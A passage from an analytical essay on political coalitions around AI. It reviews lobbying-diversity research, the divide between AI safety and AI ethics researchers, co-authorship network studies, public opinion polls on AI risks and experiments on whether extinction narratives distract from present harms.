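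To reduce these problems, Lorenz adjusted for the total number of groups lobbying, the balance between the two sides, the sponsor's party and committee seat, the number of cosponsors and the policy area. These adjustments deal with the possibility that a bill attracts more lobbyists as it advances, but not with lobbyists who know from private conversations that a bill is likely to move. Lorenz replies that new kinds of interest would have to join the supporters' side consistently to produce his result, and that nobody has shown that they do. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about groups that join late, but a weaker one to the concern about groups that spot a likely winner early.

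He also checked whether diversity mattered most where a chair would find the signal most useful. The relationship was stronger for bills from the majority party, whose prospects are often uncertain, than for bills from the minority party, most of which fail. But groups that back bills they expect to pass would also concentrate on the majority's bills, so this result fits both explanations.

The choice of bills probably introduces a smaller error. MapLight researches newsworthy bills, and it covered about 9% of all bills introduced in the later years of Lorenz's sample. About 21% of the bills it covered got out of committee, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz expects this selection to make his estimates too low.

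An experiment can deal with reverse causation more directly, because the researcher decides which coalition each person sees. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, a 2013 paper, describes a simulation in which congressional staff chose health policy priorities after lobbying by credible or non-credible coalitions. The simulation varied the coalitions' credibility, not their diversity, and the staff had no voters or party leaders to satisfy. Such experiments can test whether staff use coalitions as a shortcut, but not whether an alliance would get a real bill passed. A better test would send congressional offices letters on the same bill, randomly assign whether each letter's signatories were similar or dissimilar to one another, and record what the legislators did.

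### When diversity helped

Junk's result on salience is the most useful for deciding when to look for unlike partners. She expected policymakers to worry more about making a decision without broad support when many lobbyists were watching. Coalition members also have more reason to settle their differences when they face strong competition. On an issue that attracts few lobbyists, they still have to put effort into working together, but policymakers have less reason to reward them. A few like-minded experts might therefore do better than a broad alliance on an obscure technical rule.

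Her sample has fewer than three coalitions per issue, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. Her measure of salience also concerns lobbyists, and an issue can be prominent in the news even if few lobbyists work on it.

In Congress, diverse support mattered more when different parties controlled the presidency and at least one chamber. Legislation then has to satisfy a wider range of people, so a chair gains more from evidence of broad appeal. The Congress elected in November 2026 meets that condition because it has Democratic majorities and the president is a Republican. But diverse support did not make up for a sponsor's weak position. Lorenz found that when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, minority-party bills with more diverse support were less successful, a result he called puzzling.

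The kind of diversity matters too. Lorenz's measure would count an alliance of unions, environmentalists and civil-rights groups as diverse even if all of them usually support Democrats. The political scientist Jesse Crosson, interviewed in *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025), describes groups taking positions outside their expertise to unite the coalition around one party, and warns that this might stop them from building the wider alliances they need to pass laws. Neither Lorenz's result nor Dwidar's shows that allies from both parties would help, and Dwidar found no advantage for bipartisan coalitions in agency rulemaking, which doesn't require winning a vote.

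Junk's *Success through cooperation* (LSE, 2019) describes a companion study in which working actively with others raised perceived influence most for groups with few resources. But these groups may have to change what they ask for. Van Dyke and Amos cite the Ogoni people of Nigeria, who played down their main goal, indigenous rights and autonomy, and emphasised environmental damage to win support from organisations such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club.

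*The Logic of Brokerage* (2025) uses a survey of about 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries to study groups that mediate between opposing camps. These groups can gain lasting access to policymakers across many issues, but they risk damaging their reputation and losing their members' support. Studies that examine one bill at a time would miss most of that access and damage.

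## The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

People have been trying to reconcile AI safety and AI ethics researchers for at least ten years. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described two camps (Baum, 2016). One wanted immediate action against superintelligent computers, even if they were centuries away, because the catastrophe could be so large. The other considered this fear speculative and preferred to concentrate on AI that already existed or soon would. Baum thought both could support measures that dealt with near and distant dangers at once. The dispute matters outside universities because legislators and campaigners rely on researchers to explain what AI does now and what it might do next.

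### Proposals to reconcile the two camps

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists". He suggested instead distinguishing "intellectualists", who develop AI because it interests them, from "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Presentists and futurists could both be societalists. Baum thought they could jointly persuade more AI researchers to care about those effects, support research on safer designs, and back policies that covered near-term and long-term AI.

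Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) blamed the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for conflating four questions: how capable the AI systems are, what impacts they have, how certain those impacts are and how extreme they are. A terrorist attack planned with AI, for example, might be near, uncertain and extreme, which neither label captures.

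Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the camps cooperate without settling their disagreement. They borrowed Sunstein's concept of an incompletely theorized agreement, which they thought suited urgent problems where the underlying disputes couldn't be resolved soon. Stricter norms for publishing risky research, for instance, would appeal both to people who fear that criminals will misuse today's systems and to people who fear the open release of far more powerful ones. They also suggested joint work on disinformation, on surveillance and manipulation, and on military AI, where the Future of Life Institute had already campaigned for years with activists and lawyers.

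Their case for unity draws on the history of earlier technologies. In 2003 a public dispute between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to influence policy. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set shared standards for genetic engineering, and technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for the arms-control treaty of 1972. The last comparison is a little generous to AI researchers, because the arms-control scientists shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, whereas AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real.

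Stix and Maas admitted that such agreements could be brittle and could cut useful conversations short. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy might both have preferred another if they had kept talking. To keep groups from agreeing only on a phrase, such as "ensure responsible AI development", Stix and Maas wanted measures as specific as a certification scheme with named tests.

### The pause letter and the reply

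The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) did almost the opposite of what Stix and Maas had recommended, because it tied a demand to one camp's reasons. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and eventually collected 31,810 signatures. It also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). According to *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the signatories included Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 that the two camps' concerns were connected.

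The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper warned that exaggerated claims about language models make people imagine a sentient being behind the text. The four did not welcome the citation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute published their reply on 31 March (DAIR, 2023).

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded by accusing the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". They wrote that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority,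 for drawing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". The four researchers wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and making them accountable for their products. They also wanted a say for people AI already affects, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers, artists and the workers who filter chatbots' disturbing output.

The two texts overlapped more than the reply's tone suggests. Both called for labels or watermarks on synthetic media, and both rejected leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". The letter also mentioned job losses, though as a future possibility. Both groups of signatories might have signed a shorter text that demanded watermarks and disclosure.

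The two groups found it harder to agree on the pause itself. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", which is a fair objection to any law based on that threshold. She also argued that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, which gave critics of those systems a reason to want a different measure.

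### What each side holds against the other

AI ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the result as "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Experiments can test the complaint's assumption that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about another.

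Ethics researchers also suspect that talk of extinction risk serves the companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. On this view, a warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises its power, and draws attention to what the product might do later and away from what its maker has already done. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors insisted that accountability lies with the builders.

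This could explain why an executive would sign, but it explains less well why Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist, and many other researchers signed the same statement. The danger could also be real even if companies profit from discussing it, just as the bootleggers' profits did not make Yandle's Baptists less sincere.

AI safety researchers have the reverse complaint, that a focus on present harms neglects the largest danger. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, far more than anyone attributes to biased software. On this view, even a small probability justifies a great deal of work. Critics reply that nobody can justify the 1% figure, because there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate it. Stix and Maas attribute part of the quarrel to this disagreement over how much uncertainty people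 should accept before they act.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers also complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the detail an engineer needs to change a model. Some are cruder and dismiss their opponents as people who deny what AI can do. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the quarrel spreading through social media, conferences and public wagers between researchers. It accepts that money and competition contribute to the quarrel but rejects them as the whole explanation.

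Parts of both sides' arguments have weakened over time. In 2016, people who feared superintelligence could concede that it might be centuries away, but Jacob Coxon's warning was about this decade, so someone who believes him can be alarmed without accepting longtermism. Stix and Maas expected surveillance and job automation to become more disruptive as AI improved, which gives safety researchers less reason to leave those subjects to others.

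### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They gathered all 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences, including the main ones on machine learning and language processing and three on AI ethics or safety. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". After using a language model to remove papers that mentioned these subjects only in passing, they had 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

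They labelled each paper by its search terms. A paper with only safety terms was pure safety (2,874 papers), a paper with only ethics terms was pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then linked authors who had written together, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

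Roytburg and Miller calculated that 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same field, a measure of homophily, or the tendency to work with one's own side. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

These three numbers are consistent if every author in the network belongs to one field or the other. For every 1,000 links that involve a safety author, 735 stay within safety and 265 cross to ethics. Those 265 are the 31.8% of ethics authors' links that cross to safety, so another 568 links stay within ethics. In total, 1,303 of the 1,568 links, or 83.1%, stay within one field. If the same authors had paired up regardless of field, only about half of the links would have stayed within one field.

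But Roytburg and Miller's own labels classed 51% of these authors as mixed, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted them. Each was probably assigned to the side their papers leaned towards. Two authors who belonged wholly to opposite fields could never have a link, because any paper they wrote together would count towards both their labels. This rule also pushes the result up, because a paper about fairness moves all its co-authors' labels towards ethics, so co-authors tend to share a label however they met. Roytburg and Miller compared their figures with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but that comparison doesn't remove this effect. Their 83.1% is therefore probably too high, and many of the people it describes have used both fields' vocabulary.

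The split looks smaller among papers than among researchers. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, homophily fell to 71.2%, and more than half of the links involving a safety paper were to papers outside safety.

A few authors account for most of the connections between the fields. A safety author and an ethics author can usually be linked through a chain of co-authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0% of the shortest chains, and the top 5% appeared on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers and is extremely fragile. Yet when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of this dependence therefore reflects academic co-authorship in general, where a few prolific people connect everybody else. Removing the 100 best-connected authors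 reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same in the shuffled networks.

The chains also show a real but small distance between the fields. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author.

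Conference papers are an imperfect sample of either community. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and blog posts, where many safety researchers publish, and their search terms brought in people who study jailbreaking or interpretability but have no interest in extinction risk. The gap between ethics researchers and those who fear losing control of AI could be wider than these figures suggest.

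### Four attitudes to the other side

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's field. Both researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kasirzadeh also lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind. They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

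A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's arguments, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the combinations of high and low scores produced four attitudes.

| Attitude | Engagement and integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
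|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High, low | 1.48% | 0.34% | Exposes whose evidence counts as authoritative | Personal attacks and lost common ground |
| Disengagement | Low, low | 96.0% | 94.8% | Lets researchers get on with technical work | Caricatures go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low, high | 1.36% | 2.71% | Broad coalitions and a united front towards regulators | One side uses the other's concerns as cover |
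| Critical bridging | High, high | 1.19% | 2.14% | Joint work that keeps disagreements in view | May weaken demands on governance |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. But 59 papers bridged the fields and 32 confronted the other field, so most papers that seriously engaged with the other field were constructive.

The 95.4% of papers that showed disengagement are poor evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they labeled papers that way simply for not engaging with the other field's arguments. A researcher who measures errors in a medical scanner may have no reason to discuss superintelligence.

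The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing.

One paper distinguishes between bridging communities, worldviews and research problems, and argues only for the last. The two communities have different priorities and funders, so merging them may be impossible, and independent lines of inquiry may be worth keeping. Shared problems are easier to identify. Both fields ask whether tests of AI systems measure what developers claim. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, about three-quarters from each field address this theme. Safeguards can also conflict, since methods that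 reduce toxic output have made models more biased against marginalised groups, which an engineer who knows only one field's concerns could easily miss.

Public oversight is the shared problem closest to politics. It appeared in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that did. It also appeared in seven of the 26 ethics papers that confronted AI safety, so some of the ethics researchers most critical of AI safety share safety researchers' interest in audits and enforcement. A coalition could start with them, although they are also the least likely to trust an invitation to join one.

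Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging because coexistence leaves tensions unresolved and allows both fields to miss some problems. That is a sound standard for research, but a coalition may need much less, because its members can keep separate agendas and still testify for the same audit law. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their study leaves out funding, lobbying and political ideology, and that these may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges.

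### What researchers say about each other

Papers can't show whether their authors privately agree. For *Studying People to Study AI*, released in August 2026, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They grouped the survey respondents by discipline: 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on moral questions.

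The survey asked respondents to rate four dangers, including human extinction, biased decisions and the erosion of people's skills. Researchers from different disciplines rated the seriousness of each danger similarly, and on average they placed both extinction and biased decisions among the higher risks. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than social and governance researchers did, and they put less value on studies with human participants than social researchers did. One interviewee admitted suspecting that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers.

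These answers suggest that researchers disagree more about evidence than about which dangers are serious. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose purpose is to bring the two fields together. People who think extinction is a fantasy, or that bias is a distraction, probably did not attend. The survey covered research with human participants, not politics, and "technical" only roughly matches "AI safety". Even at this conference, a governance researcher complained that "the safety groups have money and presence".

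### What joint papers reveal about politics

Co-authorship is useful information for campaigners because co-authors have usually argued over evidence and wording, and each knows whether the other does the work they promised. They could become bridging members like those who helped unions and environmentalists cooperate, so a shortage of joint papers suggests a shortage of such people.

A lack of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers doesn't show that they refuse to cooperate politically, because researchers tend to write with people who share their training and attend the same conferences. An economist and a climate scientist may never write a paper together and still support the same limit on carbon. Joint authorship doesn't imply political agreement either, since two people can publish a method for interpreting models and then back opposing bills.

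Much political cooperation does not appear in academic databases. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice (now Encode AI) published a joint letter on "present harms and emerging threats". It asked for three specific American policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. Roytburg and Miller's network would not gain any links from this letter, from the workers' letter to Congress that both groups signed in 2026, or from anything done by unions, churches and parents' groups, whose members rarely write conference papers.

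Signatures on open letters, joint testimony and staff moves between organisations would be more direct evidence of political cooperation than co-authorship. A researcher could collect these for the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network and check whether co-authors also campaign together. If they don't, funding joint research would be a slow way to build a political alliance.

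## What surveys and experiments show about shared concerns

Many members of the public worry about both AI safety and AI ethics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten American adults said the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten said the same about protecting workers. If 80% chose each priority, at most 20% left out each one, so at least 60% chose both. A majority of adults therefore endorse both a central aim of AI safety groups and a central aim of unions.

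Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Its analyst Jamie Elsey found that respondents who agreed more with statements about the dangers of AI also tended to agree more with statements about its ethics. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other respects.

Some of this agreement may be only in wording. "Human control" could mean a nurse checking a chatbot's advice to one respondent and preventing extinction to another. "Safe" is also ambiguous. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and the reasons they gave in their own words were mostly inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and too little control or regulation.

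### What people fear most

Job loss is at or near the top of most lists of public concerns about AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll in March found nearly the same share, 70% (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, permanent job losses ranked second, at 71%, behind political chaos (Davis, *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, 2025).

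In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. Transformer later wrote that the foundation's poll had put existential risk last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. Seismic's similar result came from a separate test of campaign messages, which did not measure fear.

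Loss of control ranks much higher in some newer surveys. Most respondents to the September 2026 CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried about people using the models to harm others. A June survey by the polling company Public First (unrelated to the Anthropic-funded network of the same name) covered countries as different as Germany, India and Nigeria, and found that loss of human control was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse (GZERO Media, 2026).

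Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey found more worry about AI among women, Democrats and people on lower incomes. The Seismic Foundation put women's concern at 2.2 times men's, but its press release gives no percentages, so this could mean 22% against 10% or 66% against 30%. In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reports fear about jobs and society in every group, with more excitement among employers and men.

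Concern about AI differs less by age than it used to. Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the first time a majority of that group held this view. Concern among older adults rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, and young adults are now about as concerned as most older age groups.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under control. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising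 quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. An alliance of safety groups and unions therefore starts with support in both parties, and adding an environmental demand would probably shift its support toward Democrats.

### How wording moves extinction up and down the list

How common concern about human extinction from AI appears to be depends partly on how pollsters ask. When Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name likely causes of human extinction, without suggesting any, 9% mentioned AI and 58% mentioned climate change. In an older YouGov poll that asked 20,810 American adults directly how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A direct question brings up a possibility that many people would not have thought of. The polls also covered different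 countries, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference.

| What respondents had to do | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name likely causes of extinction unprompted | British public, Rethink Priorities | 9% named AI |
| Say how concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 20,810 US adults, YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rate the importance of keeping AI under human control | US adults, AP-NORC, in Labow | About 80% extremely or very important |
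| Pick the most and least motivating of four messages | 1,063 people in the US, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Existential risk lowest of six themes |

The last row is the Seismic message test. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom worked for the foundation, wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, gives high scores to messages that people often pick as most likely and rarely as least likely.

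Forced-choice testing is good at separating messages that people would all rate as "important" on an ordinary scale. But it yields only relative scores, so one theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. Suppose a mother rates her alarm at 9 out of 10 for her children and 8 for extinction. She will choose the message about children whenever the two appear together, and extinction will score badly even though it frightens her.

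Jobs scored highest, and children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it did worst "across all demographics", but they later report that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They also found that one weak message, about an AI therapist, lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, that average rose to zero, meaning people chose the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. The average for existential risk also depends on only three messages, so better writing might improve its position.

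The researchers tested this because they think talk of extinction fails: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other fields and haven't tested them on AI. Their evidence that public concern about loss of control was stagnant also predates the autonomous cyberattacks of 2026, so the test may well rank the messages differently now.

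Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative views of AI than positive ones in all of them. The exact size of the majority is much less certain, partly because offering a middle answer changes the result. In Pew's survey, 37% of respondents chose "equally concerned and excited", and only 9% were mainly excited.

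### Reading an advocate's poll

The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. In its most quoted finding, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies can develop it safely. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes its methods openly, so it is useful for studying how such results come about.

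In one of its two kinds of question, the institute asked respondents to choose between opposing statements. Statement A described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. Statement B described fast progress, few heavy rules, and safety that comes mainly from engineering and testing. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%.

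Statement A is in effect a coalition platform. A parent could choose it for the clause on children, and a civil libertarian for the clause on privacy. The 80% figure measures how many people prefer the package to a rather unattractive alternative, but it doesn't measure how many would support each clause alone, or still support it after hearing the drawbacks.

The superintelligence question appears to be of the second kind, in which people agreed or disagreed with a single statement. Only 9% disagreed, and 22% did neither. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, and this one included a reassuring condition and didn't mention the possible downsides of a ban. It is fairer to compare the result with those for other statements in the same format. Among those the institute reported, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and 77%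 backed criminal penalties for executives in some cases. The ban on superintelligence had the lowest agreement, though a large majority still supported it.

The sample was also less informative than its size suggests. A simple random sample of 1,004 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, but the institute reports 4.7, which is what a simple random sample of about 435 people would give. The margin is larger mostly because of weighting, in which pollsters count some respondents more than others to match the electorate. The institute also weighted people by how well they did on attention checks, including questions about politicians who don't exist. The larger margin matters little for a lead of 60 points, but more for comparisons between Trump and Harris voters, who each made up only about half the sample.

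The same difficulty arises in Future of Life Institute (2025), where half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects governments to require safeguards could give that answer without being worried.

Independent pollsters have asked similar questions in more neutral terms. When AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", the Los Angeles Times reports. The 64% is close to the institute's 69%, but the gap between the parties was roughly 25 points, compared with 16 points between the shares of Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) who chose Statement A. Combining many popular protections in one statement probably hides some partisan disagreement.

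Pollsters for CBS News also asked about the benefits of AI. Most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and most thought AI could bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, while many wanted to slow it down. These answers are consistent with the institute's finding, because a person can want new medicines and oppose superintelligence. But they suggest that support for a ban would fall once opponents argued that China would ignore it.

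### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested AI ethics researchers' complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants from the online panel Prolific, in samples balanced by gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

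The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single subject, which was either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

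Reading stories about extinction modestly raised concern about extinction. In the first study, participants who read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than those who read nothing. In the third study, the difference was 0.25 points.

If the complaint were right, the same stories should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The only sign of this came in the second study, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but also rated them 0.36 points more likely. Neither result was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, though the drop in impact came close (adjusted p = 0.051). The adjustment matters because testing their 69 preregistered hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance alone.

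The third study was larger, and each participant rated every outcome instead of just one. It did not find the drop again. People who had read about extinction rated impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance (reported p = 0.45). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely. In the first study, stories about extinction even raised the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points.

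Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely, but about equal in impact if they happened.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. They are weaker evidence about politics, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Separate rating scales also let people score everything highly, whereas a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction draws away funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

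AI safety advocates have the opposite fear, that campaigning on jobs and children will draw attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment included a group that read about immediate harms, but their article doesn't give effect sizes for that question. Their results therefore offer some reassurance to a union considering an alliance, but less evidence to a safety group.

Experiments that vary the messenger could help both sides. Trippenbach and colleagues varied what people read but not who was speaking, so their test can't show whether a union leader would be more convincing about superintelligence than a computer scientist. They did test messages that stressed consensus or the number of people who already agreed, but on jobs and children these did worse than messages that described a risk. An unlikely alliance may therefore impress legislators without doing much to persuade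 ordinary voters.

### When some activists go further than others

Coalition partners may also worry about what their allies' most confrontational members will do. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect such members have on the rest of their movement, whether good or bad. The best-known studies of it are about causes other than AI safety.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments in 2022, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as violence or property destruction. The researchers described the moderate group the same way throughout. They concluded that the moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, which made people identify with it more. A radical agenda on its own did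 not have this effect.

If that last finding carries over to AI, a far-reaching demand won't by itself make a request for audits look moderate. PauseAI's demand for a pause on AGI goes further than an audit law, but its protests are peaceful.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in a 2024 study. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, and to support it more. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time. People who followed the summit may have noticed both organisations in the news and warmed to the moderate one.

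In both studies, members of the public could tell the moderate group from the radical one. That is harder when a movement is small and few people know its organisations by name. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A newspaper reader who had never heard of PauseAI would probably link it to the suspect, and might not see any contrast between them.

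The studies also measured public support, which isn't a coalition partner's main concern. A church or a teachers' union answers to its own members and may leave the coalition over one violent incident, even if public support doesn't change.

### From opinions to votes, money and turnout

Stated opinion is a poor guide to what people will do. If 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, more than 170 million people hold that view. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred at most. One afternoon in one city is an unfair test, but even a national march a thousand times as large would include only about one in 900 of the people who think AI is developing too fast.

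A 2025 Waging Nonviolence article gives a reason for the difference. It lists five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a dramatic event that brings it to a head, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. Opinion polls measure only the first. Existing organisations can supply some of the rest, as unions and churches already have halls, staff and members who turn up. This gives safety groups a strong practical reason to want partners.

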